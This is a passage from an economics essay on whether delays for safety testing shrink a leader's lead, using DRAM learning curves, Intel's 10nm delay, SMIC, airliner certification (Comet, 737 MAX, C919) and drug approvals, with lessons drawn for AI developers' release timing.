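Irwin and Klenow estimated how much of this experience stays inside a firm. They used quarterly data on shipments and prices from 1974 to 1992, covering 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. Since firms don't publish what each chip costs them, Irwin and Klenow inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a standard model of competition.

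They assumed that a firm's costs depend on its accumulated experience, and that experience comes from its own past output plus some fraction of everyone else's. They then estimated the fraction. It came out at about 0.28 for firms in the same country and 0.32 for foreign firms, a difference too small to matter. Rounding both to 0.3:

experience = own past output + 0.3 × other firms' past output

On average, costs fell by about 20 percent each time experience doubled. A firm learned roughly three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one.

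Suppose Alder has made eight million memory chips and Birch has made none. Birch starts with experience equivalent to making 2.4 million chips, all of it gained from Alder's work, and its costs are about 47 percent higher than Alder's. Once Birch has made two million chips of its own, its costs are about 24 percent higher. The follower gets a head start from the leader's work, but it has to make many chips itself to close the rest of the gap.

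A leader that stopped production would therefore slow its own learning more than its rival's. Each chip that Alder doesn't make deprives Alder of a full chip's worth of experience, but deprives Birch of only three-tenths of a chip's worth.

In total, though, firms learned more from their rivals combined than from their own production, because the rest of the world's output was typically more than three times any one firm's. Irwin and Klenow couldn't determine how firms learned from each other. It may have been through engineers changing jobs, conversations or joint ventures, and only some of these depend on a product being on sale.

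The average learning rate is more robust than the estimates for individual chip generations. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend over time, the average barely changed, at 18 percent, but the estimate for one generation fell to about 1 percent and another rose to over 30 percent. A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, accounted for firms making several products at once and found smaller learning effects, which were strongest early in a product's life.

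Experience making one generation of memory chip also helped firms little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a benefit large enough to matter in only two of the seven cases they tested. Seven firms entered the market at the 64K generation without having made the previous one, while five others left. A memory maker that fell behind could try again a few years later on fairly even terms.

### Intel's 10-nanometre delay

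Delay was harder to recover from in logic chips, where Intel long led the world in manufacturing. In 2011 it began producing 22-nanometre chips with a new fin-shaped transistor. TSMC did not deliver its first fully functional customer chip with fin-shaped transistors until 2014, so by that measure Intel led by about three years.

Intel's 10-nanometre process was due in the second half of 2016, according to AnandTech's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*. In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, moved the first chip to the second half of 2017 (IEEE Spectrum, *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips*). The date slipped again, and in spring 2018 Krzanich moved volume production from later that year to 2019 (Electronic Design, *Intel Resets Clock on 10-Nanometer Manufacturing Process*, 2018). Laptop processors made on the process went on sale in quantity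 in 2019, about three years late.

The delay happened because too many of the chips were faulty, not because of safety testing. Intel had tried to pack transistors 2.7 times as densely as in its previous process. Warp2Search's *Intel outlines its struggles with 10-nm chip production* quotes Krzanich's admission that the company "bit off a little too much".

TSMC kept to its own schedule in the meantime.

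| Year | Intel | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 22nm | 28nm |
| 2014 | 14nm | 16nm (first working customer chip) |
| 2016 | 10nm planned | |
| 2018 | 10nm in low volume | 7nm |
| 2019 | 10nm in volume | 7nm with newer lithography |
| 2020 | | 5nm |
| 2022 | | 3nm |
| 2025 | | 2nm |

Node names no longer correspond to a physical measurement, and people usually compare Intel's 10nm with TSMC's 7nm, although Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* points out that the two aren't an exact match. TSMC began volume production of its 7nm in April 2018, according to its *2020 Annual Report*. So Intel went from roughly three years ahead to roughly one year behind, mostly because of its own three-year delay.

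Intel lost so much because the delay stopped its technical progress. It couldn't use a process that didn't work, either for products or as a base for better processes. Tom's Hardware notes that Intel had been stuck on its 14nm process since 2014, which hampered its ability to introduce new processor designs. In the accounting used earlier for Alder and Birch, this delay blocked the next generation almost completely (b close to 1), and the follower didn't need to see the leader's product to advance.

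Intel's 10nm delay had lasting effects. TSMC's 7nm process helped move AMD, Intel's competitor in processor design, to the front of the industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech*. Intel's next process was then due in late 2022 or early 2023, by which time TSMC planned to be producing 3nm. By 2024 Intel was paying TSMC to make the main part of some of its laptop processors, and in 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. Intel made other mistakes in those years, so the 10nm delay can't explain all of this.

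Intel later recovered some of what it had lost. By June 2026 it was shipping processors made on its 18A process, which Ahmad and Wagner class among the industry's most advanced. The recovery took more than seven years from the start of TSMC's 7nm production.

### Catching up without the best machines

Export restrictions keep SMIC from getting the most advanced lithography machines. These use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose short wavelength can print very fine patterns. TSMC began volume production with EUV in 2019, but SMIC has to use older machines and repeat the patterning steps, which costs more and creates more chances for error.

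| Type of process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16nm or 14nm | 2014 | 2019 | about 5 years |
| 7nm | 2018 | 2023 | about 5 years |
| 6nm | 2020 | 2025 | about 5 years |
| 5nm | 2020 | not by mid-2026 | about 6 years or more |

These lags are approximate. The first may be slightly too long because it runs from TSMC's first working customer chip in 2014 to SMIC's start of volume production in 2019, as reported in AnandTech's *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips*. The 7nm lag comes from Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* and is based on SMIC's second version of the process. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* describes the first version, which appeared earlier in a bitcoin-mining processor. Using that version would shorten the lag to about four years.

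The comparison with TSMC's 6nm process is based on transistor density, which Ahmad and Wagner found to be slightly higher in SMIC's latest process, N+3. But N+3 falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* calls it "significantly less scaled" than either.

For about a decade, SMIC has advanced at roughly TSMC's pace without getting closer. G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights told ITIF in 2024 that Chinese companies were still two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. Throughout this time, SMIC could examine TSMC's chips as soon as phones containing them went on sale.

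SMIC seems to have learned from TSMC's chips, since its 2023 process is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's 7nm process (heise online, *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*). People also brought knowledge from TSMC. Liang Mong Song, one of SMIC's two chief executives when it began 14nm production, had been a senior researcher there. But SMIC was still about five years behind, which suggests that it lacked machines and experience more than information about the product. Keeping the 7nm chips off the market for a few months would probably have given TSMC very little protection.

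Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC could match the density of TSMC's 5nm process without EUV, but they expect this to take longer than its last step and cost more. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's small manufacturing capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

Huawei has responded by stacking layers of circuitry. On 1 October 2026 it launched a phone with the first such processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro. 吕 (2026) reports in *绝境突围的麒麟芯片* that Huawei says the chip has 53.5 percent more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. A figure like this counts every layer above the same area of silicon, so it doesn't show that SMIC has caught up in making any one layer. Huawei, as a follower, is looking for a way to advance without the machines it can't buy.

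### When Intel released too soon

Intel's and SMIC's delays have nothing to do with testing, so a better case is the race between Intel and AMD to sell the fastest PC processor. They compared processors by clock speed, measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of cycles per second. AMD reached 1 GHz first, in March 2000. Intel soon matched it, but its 1 GHz chips were hard to get, according to *Intel Recalls 1.13GHz Pentium* (Bekker, 2000).

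On 31 July Intel (2000) introduced a 1.13 GHz Pentium III as "the world's highest performance microprocessor for PCs". Hardware enthusiasts who reviewed it soon found that it couldn't finish some ordinary jobs. For example, all three chips that reviewers tried failed to compile the Linux operating system (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Admits Problems With Pentium III 1.13 GHz*). On 28 August Intel stopped shipments and recalled the chip, hours after AMD had said it was shipping its fastest processors yet (Richtmyer, 2000, *Intel conducts chip recall*).

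Intel planned to bring the chip back after about two months of further testing, with a better check on each chip leaving the factory (Krewell, 2000, *Intel Recalls 1.13GHz Pentium III*). If Intel had spent those two months testing before the launch, AMD would have taken the speed record on 28 August, as it did anyway. By launching early, Intel had four weeks in first place and then an embarrassing recall. Two months wasn't enough, and the 1.13 GHz Pentium III did not return until 2001.

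It isn't certain that Intel cut its testing short to beat AMD. Krewell attributed the fault to Intel pushing an ageing design to its limit. But reviewers with a few samples found the fault within weeks, so more testing before launch would very likely have found it too.

The recall was cheap because Intel had shipped very few of the chips. An earlier flaw cost much more, since a great many of the affected chips were already in use. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, discovered that Intel's original Pentium, on sale since 1993, gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. A few entries were missing from a lookup table in the chip. Most users would never have noticed, and Intel at first offered replacements only to people who could show that they needed them. After a public outcry, it offered one to any owner who asked and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

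Intel remained the dominant maker of PC processors after both episodes. A bad release embarrassed the company and cost it money, but it lost its manufacturing lead because it went three years without a working process.

### From chips to AI models

Intel's 10nm delay is more like a pause in AI training, or a ban on using a model for research when AI does much of the research, than like safety testing. Either could shorten a developer's lead by a month for every month it lasts, as the delay did to Intel's. A model in testing already works, whereas Intel's process did not, so Intel's delay should not be used to forecast how safety testing would affect an AI developer's lead.

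SMIC's experience probably makes release look safer for an AI leader than it is. A photograph of a transistor doesn't help a rival manufacture one, but a rival can train its own model directly on a released model's answers. Theft is also more damaging in AI, because a stolen chip design is of little use without a factory and years of practice, while anyone with enough computing power can use stolen model weights. Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to the machines SMIC lacks, since a follower can't get it by studying the leader's product.

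The evidence on memory chips is harder to apply to AI. Memory makers learned from running their own factories. If AI developers learn in the same way from serving their own customers, a leader that delays a release loses some useful experience. But a memory maker could miss one generation and compete in the next, because experience with one generation helped little with the next. AI developers use each model to help build its successor, so a developer that falls behind in one generation may find it harder to build the next one.

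Of the semiconductor cases, the two flawed Pentiums apply best to AI, with one difference. Intel had to physically replace each faulty chip, while a developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw it for every customer at once. This makes mistakes cheaper to fix after release, which weakens the commercial case for testing first. But a fix doesn't undo harm the model has already caused, and open-weight models are harder to recall than any chip.

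## What do jet airliners show about testing and lost leads?

Airliner makers have less choice about how long to test than Intel had with the Pentium III, because a regulator must approve each new type before it can carry passengers. Competing makers go through much the same process, so airliners show what happens to a lead when everybody has to test. The de Havilland Comet and the Boeing 737 MAX are also famous cases of a company losing ground after a flawed product went into service.

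### Certification

*Aircraft certification*, a guide from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, describes four steps to certification. First, the maker presents its design and EASA sets the safety rules that will apply. The two then agree on how the maker will show that the design meets each rule. In the third and longest step, the maker shows this through analysis, simulation, ground tests (such as bird strikes on the structure) and flight tests. If the results satisfy EASA, it issues a certificate. EASA allows five years for a large aircraft and can extend that period.

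The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes five to nine years to certify a new aircraft type and typically three to five to certify a changed version of an existing type. The FAA and its European counterpart also validate each other's certificates, so Airbus and Boeing have to satisfy both regulators.

Those years overlap with development, so they overstate the delay. The time from first flight to first airline service is closer to a release delay, though makers also use that time to build aircraft and finish the design.

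| Airliner | First flight | First airline service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Havilland Comet 1 | July 1949 | May 1952 | 33 months |
| Boeing 707 | December 1957 | October 1958 | 10 months |
| Airbus A320neo | September 2014 | January 2016 | 16 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX | January 2016 | May 2017 | 16 months |
| COMAC C919 | May 2017 | May 2023 | 72 months |

(The 707 had a head start, because Boeing had been flying a prototype since 1954.)

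The A320neo and the 737 MAX are direct competitors. They first flew 16 months apart, and each entered service 16 months after its first flight, so certification delayed both aircraft without changing the gap between them. The accounting for Alder and Birch predicts this result when both companies test for the same length of time.

### The Comet

The British company de Havilland made the Comet, the world's first jet airliner, which entered service with the airline BOAC on 2 May 1952. No American jet airliner had yet flown. Boeing committed to building a prototype that spring, and in October Pan American, the leading American international airline, ordered three of a planned long-range version of the Comet.

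Accidents began within months. Comets crashed on take-off at Rome and Karachi, and in May 1953 one broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. On 10 January 1954 another broke up near Elba, killing all 35 on board. BOAC grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes without having found the cause. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew the Comet's permission to fly.

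Engineers at a government laboratory then put a whole Comet in a water tank. They pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the change in pressure on each flight. In June 1954 the cabin split open after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including 1,221 real flights made before the test. The cause was metal fatigue. Repeated loads, each of which the metal could easily bear, had grown a crack from the corner of an opening in the skin. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples only 900.

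De Havilland had tested a section of cabin by pumping it up to twice the working pressure, and in 1953 the same section survived more than 16,000 simulated flights. But the earlier overload had made the metal around the openings more resistant to fatigue, so the section outlasted the cabins that passengers flew in. Running the same test for longer would not have exposed the problem, though testing an ordinary cabin probably would have. The water tank test suggests that this would have taken months at most.

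The Comet returned to airline service on 4 October 1958, when the larger Comet 4 began the first jet service across the Atlantic. Pan American began its own transatlantic jet service with the Boeing 707 on 26 October. Boeing was thus 22 days behind the Comet 4 and almost six and a half years behind the original Comet, which had entered service in 1952.

The crashes kept the Comet out of airline service for four and a half years, and it lost its early orders. In October 1955 Pan American ordered 20 Boeing 707s and 25 of Douglas's competing DC-8s.

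But the Comet was also small, and more testing would not have changed that. The first version carried 36 to 44 passengers about 1,500 miles. The Comet 4 flew about twice as far but had at most 81 seats, while the Boeing 707 was faster and could carry well over a hundred people. The Comet 4 series had no repeat of the fatigue failures and began the first transatlantic jet service, but airlines bought fewer than 80 of them, compared with more than 800 707s and 556 DC-8s.

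The crashes probably explain why de Havilland lost the years from 1954 to 1958, and the Comet's size and range explain much of what happened afterwards. Boeing's prototype flew in July 1954, three months before the public inquiry into the crashes opened, so a larger rival was coming in any case. But the two explanations overlap, because de Havilland spent years repairing an old design when it might have been working on a bigger one.

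Boeing and Douglas also learned from the inquiry, which published its findings. Boeing gave the 707 a thicker skin and reinforcement to stop a crack from spreading. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, recalled that people at the American companies had privately told him that the same thing would have happened to them if it hadn't happened to the Comet first. If they were right, de Havilland paid for a lesson that its followers got free. Had it found the fault in its own tank and kept quiet, they might have had to discover it for themselves. (For passengers, of course, it was much better that they didn't.)

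### The 737 MAX

In 2010 Boeing was the follower. That December Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. In January 2011 James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner business, told staff he didn't expect to put new engines on the competing 737. He preferred an all-new aircraft towards the end of the decade. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August 2011 Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines.

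This history appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which cites an analyst's estimate that an all-new aircraft would have cost about $10 billion and the new engines about $3 billion. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own records and from interviews with its managers.

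The committee found that competition with the A320neo led Boeing to make extensive efforts to cut costs and stay on schedule. Boeing had a clock counting down to milestones such as the first flight. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours of retesting for the aircraft's electronics to save money, and considered cutting 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. In 2013 managers rejected an additional check on airspeed readings, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required pilots to train in a simulator, which Boeing wanted its customers to avoid.

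The MAX's larger engines sat further forward, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could be a problem. When MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, and got the agency's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

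A Lion Air MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until 18 November 2020. The grounding lasted 20 months, longer than the 16 months by which the MAX had trailed the A320neo. By early 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost twice the estimated cost of an all-new aircraft.

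Boeing might have prevented the crashes without a longer testing period by acting on the simulator result and its employee's question about the sensor, both of which it had before certification. The FAA spent about five years certifying the MAX, the top of its usual range for a changed design, and a draft FAA review between the crashes found that the aircraft complied with the rules. An equally long certification would have worked better if the FAA had known about the simulator result and the employee's question.

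Boeing fell behind Airbus within a year. It delivered 806 airliners in 2018, slightly more than Airbus's 800, but only 380 in 2019, when Airbus delivered 863. Boeing was still well behind in October 2026, with 46 deliveries (CAPA, *Boeing reports 165 commercial aircraft orders and 46 deliveries for Oct-2026*) to Airbus's 74 (Orient Aviation, *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October*, 2026). By then Airbus had built 4,855 A320neo-family aircraft and Boeing 2,515 MAXs.

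The crashes can't explain the whole gap. Airbus was already ahead at the start of 2019, with roughly 6,500 orders for the neo against 5,000 for the MAX. Boeing later had production problems with other aircraft, and in January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight, which led to another grounding and closer scrutiny.

### The C919

The Chinese state-owned company COMAC began developing the C919 in 2008 to compete with the A320 and the 737, and the plane carried its first paying passengers 15 years later. Both rival aircraft were on sale throughout that time. Chinese airlines flew hundreds of A320s, and Airbus had been assembling them in Tianjin, China, since 2008. COMAC still had to learn how to design an airliner, manufacture it consistently and prove that it was safe.

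COMAC needed more than five years after the C919's first flight to prove the jet airworthy to the Chinese regulator alone. Chen (2026), in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*, reported that European pilots were finishing their own flight tests in July 2026, with no date for a certificate. COMAC had delivered 43 C919s by the end of September, according to *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. At its October pace, Airbus delivers 43 airliners in less than three weeks.

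COMAC also buys its engines and much of its electronics from Western companies. The US Commerce Department has begun to limit how many parts these companies may ship to COMAC (ch-aviation, *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC*). CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* attributes a 35 percent fall in deliveries to tighter access to parts.

COMAC could freely study the leader's product, as SMIC could with TSMC's chips, and still remained years behind. Holding back the A320neo for a few extra months would have given Airbus hardly any more protection from COMAC, but it would have shortened Airbus's lead over Boeing by a few months, because Boeing was working to its own schedule.

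### Are the famous failures typical?

The Comet and the MAX show that a failure after release can delay a company far longer than testing would have. The Comet's failure set its maker back years, while more testing would probably have taken months. But people remember these two aircraft because they failed so badly, so they can't show how often a hurried release goes wrong. When a maker tests too little and avoids a failure, the risk it took may never come to light. Golder and Tellis found the opposite bias in research on pioneers, where databases had left out the failures. A company can't decide how long to test from disasters alone, because they show how much harm a failure can do but not how likely one is.

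The consequences of a safety failure also vary. Regulators grounded Boeing's 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw some of the same weaknesses in design and oversight in those incidents that it later found in the MAX. But nobody died, and the 787 was carrying passengers again by the end of April, well before Airbus's competing A350 entered service in 2015.

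The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 kept its lead over Lockheed's similar TriStar despite a deadly fault that its maker could have fixed before anyone died. It entered service in August 1971, eight months before the TriStar. A cargo door had burst open in a ground test in 1970, another did so in flight in 1972, and in 1974 a third caused a crash near Paris that killed 346 people. The DC-10 still outsold the TriStar by 446 (including 60 military tankers) to 250, and Lockheed stopped making airliners. The TriStar was late mainly because its engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, had gone bankrupt, so this wasn't a contest between a hasty company and a careful one.

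In another case, a long testing period contributed to a maker losing its market. The Bristol Britannia, a British long-range airliner with turbine-driven propellers, first flew in August 1952. After the Comet crashes, the British authorities demanded lengthy tests, and the engines proved liable to lose power in icing conditions. The Britannia entered service in February 1957, only 20 months before the 707. By then airlines wanted jets, and production ended after 85 aircraft. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since the engines did need fixing. But Bristol had a limited time to sell a propeller airliner before the jets arrived, and it spent much of that time on tests and repairs.

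Boeing may have lost sales in the same way with the 737 MAX 10, the largest MAX, which it built to compete with Airbus's A321neo. The A321neo has carried passengers since 2017. The MAX 10 first flew in June 2021, and the FAA certified it only on 20 October 2026. FLYING's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* mentions problems with the MAX 10's engine de-icing system. In 2024 United Airlines, one of the plane's biggest customers, arranged to lease 35 A321neos because it could no longer count on the MAX 10 arriving on time. Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, expects deliveries to begin in 2027, about ten years after the A321neo entered service.

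However, most customers seem to have waited. EconoTimes' *FAA Clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 for Deliveries With 1,555 Orders* (2026) counts more than 30 customers, whose orders make up over 30 percent of the MAX order book. They had few alternatives, since Airbus is the only other large supplier and has sold its production years ahead. A customer waiting for an AI model can often switch to a competitor's the same day, so an AI developer shouldn't count on its customers to wait as long.

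## What do drug approvals show about the cost of waiting?

New drugs are far more common than new airliners, for which most of the evidence comes from a few famous aircraft. Companies must test each drug for years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve it before it goes on sale, and the main steps all leave dated records. Researchers can therefore measure how long the first drug of its kind had the market to itself, how far along its rivals were when it went on sale, and roughly how much a company loses from a few months' delay.

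A company chooses a molecule, tests it in the laboratory and in animals, and then tries it on people. Phase I trials mainly test safety and dose in a small group. Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA then reviews the results, which takes about ten months, or six for a priority review. *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004) puts the average time from discovery to approval at 10 to 15 years.

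Drug trials are an imperfect comparison for delaying the release of a finished AI model. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so much of the testing is done to find out whether there is a product at all. An AI developer can also use an unreleased model in its own work, whereas a drug company can't use an unapproved drug to discover the next one.

### Racers or copiers?

A drug *class* is a group of drugs that treat the same conditions and have a similar structure or work in the same way. Critics call the later members "me-too" drugs, which suggests that their makers waited for a rival to succeed and then copied its drug. DiMasi and Paquette checked whether the dates fit this account, using 72 classes whose first member won US approval between 1960 and 1998 and 235 later drugs in those classes.

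The median time before the first drug in a class faced a competitor from the same class fell from 10.2 years for classes that began in the 1970s to 1.2 years for those that began in 1995–98. The ulcer drug Tagamet (1977) was on the market for almost six years before Zantac, and the antidepressant Prozac (1987) for four years before Zoloft. The painkiller Celebrex, which the FDA approved on the last day of 1998, had less than five months before Vioxx.

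These figures leave out any pioneer that nobody followed, so they make leads look shorter than they were. The decline in lead times also seems to have stopped. DiMasi and Chakravarthy's later study, *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes* (2016), found a median of 2.7 years across 43 classes. *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reports a median of 2.3 years for classes that began in 2005–11. Rivals still arrive much sooner than in the 1970s, but not as soon as in the late 1990s.

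The table shows the more useful finding, which is the share of later drugs that had already reached each stage of testing when the FDA approved the first drug in their class. The last column comes from Mezher, and the others come from DiMasi and Paquette.

| Stage already begun | First approval in the 1970s | 1985–89 | 1995–98 | 2005–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in people | 27% | 67% | 96% | 90% |
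| Phase II | 10% | 48% | 83% | 83% |
| Phase III | 13% | 39% | 67% | 57% |

(Each figure for 1995–98 rests on only about 20 drugs. The 1970s column has more drugs in Phase III than in Phase II because some dates are missing.)

By the 1990s, then, the typical follower was well into its own trials before the leader had anything on sale. In the more recent classes, every later drug had a patent application on file somewhere in the world by that time, and the first drug to reach the market had often started development later than its rivals (Applied Clinical Trials' *Nearly All Later Entrants to Drug Classes Were in Clinical Testing* (2015)). *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011) uses patent and development histories to reach the same conclusion, that companies were racing each other rather than imitating the leader. The drug industry's trade association partly funded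 that work, and the industry has an interest in rebutting the charge that later drugs are "me-too" products. Still, the followers were developing their drugs years before the leader's went on sale, so it's hard to see how they could have copied it.

However, a follower could have copied the idea without having the leader's product. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, and companies present trial results at conferences, so the follower could have learned a good deal from the leader during development.

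In the terms used for Alder and Birch, a company that started from scratch on the day of the leader's approval would need around a decade (m), while the leader's actual rivals arrive within one to three years (I). Copying is so slow that any delay the rivals don't share shortens the leader's release lead. If the leader alone took an extra month over its trials, it would lose a month of that lead.

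### How much is first place worth?

Losing some or all of a lead matters commercially only if customers care who came first. Régnier and Ridley (2015), in *Forecasting Market Share in the United States Pharmaceutical Market*, estimated how much the order of entry matters, using 50 drugs that were the second, third or fourth of their kind. They chose drugs that the American and French authorities considered little or no better than existing ones, so differences in quality should not explain the results. They measured each drug's peak share of prescriptions in its first four years.

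Each quarter of delay lowered a second entrant's peak share by 0.9 percentage points, or about 0.3 points a month. Second entrants accounted for 53 percent of advertising on average. With that advertising share and no third company in the market, Régnier and Ridley's formula gives a peak share of 47 percent for a drug that launches immediately after the first, and 40 percent for one that launches two years after it. The 40 percent falls to 34 percent if a third company then enters.

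By this estimate, a drug that comes second by a few weeks loses very little, and the loss grows with the gap. A third entrant does much worse. With the same advertising, its peak share was 18 points below a second entrant's, although further delay made little difference to it. An AI leader with several rivals close behind should therefore worry more about letting two of them past than about narrowly losing to one. But the estimate rests on only 29 second entrants and 13 third entrants, and Régnier worked for the drug company Novartis.

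Other research suggests that a first mover's advantage depends on the length of its lead. In a doctoral dissertation, *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling*, Yan (2018) found that first movers had market shares about 23 percentage points higher than followers over their first five years, but that followers who arrived within two years reduced this advantage. The consultancy McKinsey (2014) studied 492 drug launches and found no advantage from a lead of a year or less and a sizeable one from a lead of three years or more.

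Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban's peer-reviewed survey *Order of Market Entry* (1995) gives a simpler rule, which ignores the gap. For ulcer drugs, an entrant's share was roughly the first drug's share divided by the square root of its place in the order:

share of the nth entrant ≈ share of the first ÷ √n

By one rule, the second drug in a class should sell about 71 percent as much as the first, and the third about 58 percent. Zantac, the second ulcer drug in its class, instead overtook the first, Tagamet, through heavy marketing and apparently milder side effects. Still, *Entry time effects and follow-on drug competition*, by Andrade, Sermet and Pichetti, found that the earliest follow-on drugs in France kept a larger market share for a long time.

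Ridley attributes the first drug's advantage to patients with chronic diseases, who take the same medicine for years and see no reason to switch to a very similar one. AI customers can switch easily, so a developer that comes second because of a safety delay would probably lose less than a drug company in the same position, though the developer that comes first would also keep less of its advantage.

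### The first may wait longest

So far the rivals have gone through much the same process, but a regulator may take longer over the first product of a kind because nobody has yet worked out what to ask about it. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that among high-risk medical devices, pioneers spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in the approval process than follow-on devices. With that delay, a pioneer that applied a year before its rival would reach the market less than five months ahead.

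Stern roughly estimates that such a delay costs a company at least 7 percent of its total spending to bring a new high-risk device to market. According to the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada, an earlier version of the study gave the 7 percent as a share of the product's expected lifetime revenue, and the delay equalled 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. In that version, financially constrained firms were also 25 to 52 percent less common among pioneers than among followers. Small firms may be leaving the slow first application to richer firms.

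Technological novelty explained little of the waiting times, but they became shorter when the FDA published clear guidelines on what evidence it wanted. In drugs, by contrast, earlier studies had found that early movers had an easier time with regulators, so the penalty for going first isn't universal. It may also be smaller against a close rival, who applies before the regulator has finished learning from the pioneer.

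The first AI model with some dangerous ability is probably more like a new device than a new drug in this respect. Its developer and outside testers have to decide what to measure and how much risk to accept, and the next developer can reuse much of that work. If so, the leader's testing period will be longer than the follower's even when both are equally careful.

### The price of four months

Companies also pay to shorten a delay. In 2006 Ridley and colleagues proposed a reward for developing treatments for neglected tropical diseases, and Congress adopted it the next year. A company that wins approval for such a treatment gets a *priority review voucher*, which the holder can use to cut the FDA's review of a different drug from about ten months to about six. Congress later added vouchers for rare childhood diseases. The company can sell its voucher, but the buyer still has to run all the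 usual trials, and the FDA can still refuse the drug.

One voucher sold for $350 million in August 2015, according to the Fuqua School of Business' *New Research Predicts Market Share for Drug Makers*. Prices then dropped. Abeona Therapeutics sold a voucher for $155 million in June 2025, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Later that year, Jazz Pharmaceuticals sold one for $200 million, which BioSpace reported as the highest price in almost a decade.

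The price has since stayed near that level. In February 2026, Fortress Biotech and its subsidiary Cyprium agreed to sell a voucher for $205 million (Salgaller, *CRADA Leads to Sale of Rare Pediatric Disease PRV* (2026)). Rocket Pharmaceuticals sold one for $180 million in April. BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026) reported that the going rate remained above $150 million even though the childhood-disease programme now runs until at least 2029. Egetis Therapeutics received a voucher in late September and agreed to sell it for $190 million. On 10 November, BioNTech said it was paying $205 million for one to speed up the review of a cancer drug in late-stage trials (trend.at, *BioNTech investiert 205 Mio. Dollar für PRV* (2026)).

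(The FDA commissioner's "national priority" vouchers are a separate scheme. Holders can't sell them, so they have no market price, and the FDA has reportedly shelved the scheme, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*.)

The buyer pays $205 million for four months, which is about $50 million a month, or $1.7 million a day. A month's delay probably costs the average drug company less, because the companies that buy vouchers are those with the most to gain from an earlier launch. A company with a minor drug wouldn't pay close to this much.

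Only part of that money is for staying ahead of rivals. Ridley gives three reasons to buy a voucher: the company gets its sales sooner, it may have longer on the market before generics arrive, and it takes some patients before a competitor can. Régnier and Ridley's estimates suggest that a second entrant that launches four months earlier gains 1.2 percentage points of peak market share, or $12 million in the peak year for a billion-dollar drug. At that rate, it would take 17 years of peak sales to bring in $205 million of revenue, and longer to make that much profit. For a drug of that size, most of the voucher's value must come from selling sooner and for longer, though the competitive part would be larger in a larger market.

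Similarly, an AI developer that delays a release gives up months of revenue whether or not it has a rival, so a large financial loss from a delay isn't evidence that its lead shrank much.

### How drug companies get some of the time back

A US patent lasts 20 years from the date of application. Drug companies usually apply before they begin trials in people, so testing takes up much of the patent's term. If the expiry date stayed fixed, a year's delay would cost a company a year of protected sales at the end of the term, when the drug is often selling best.

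The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984 returns part of this time. The extension works out roughly as follows:

extension = ½ × time in human trials + time in FDA review

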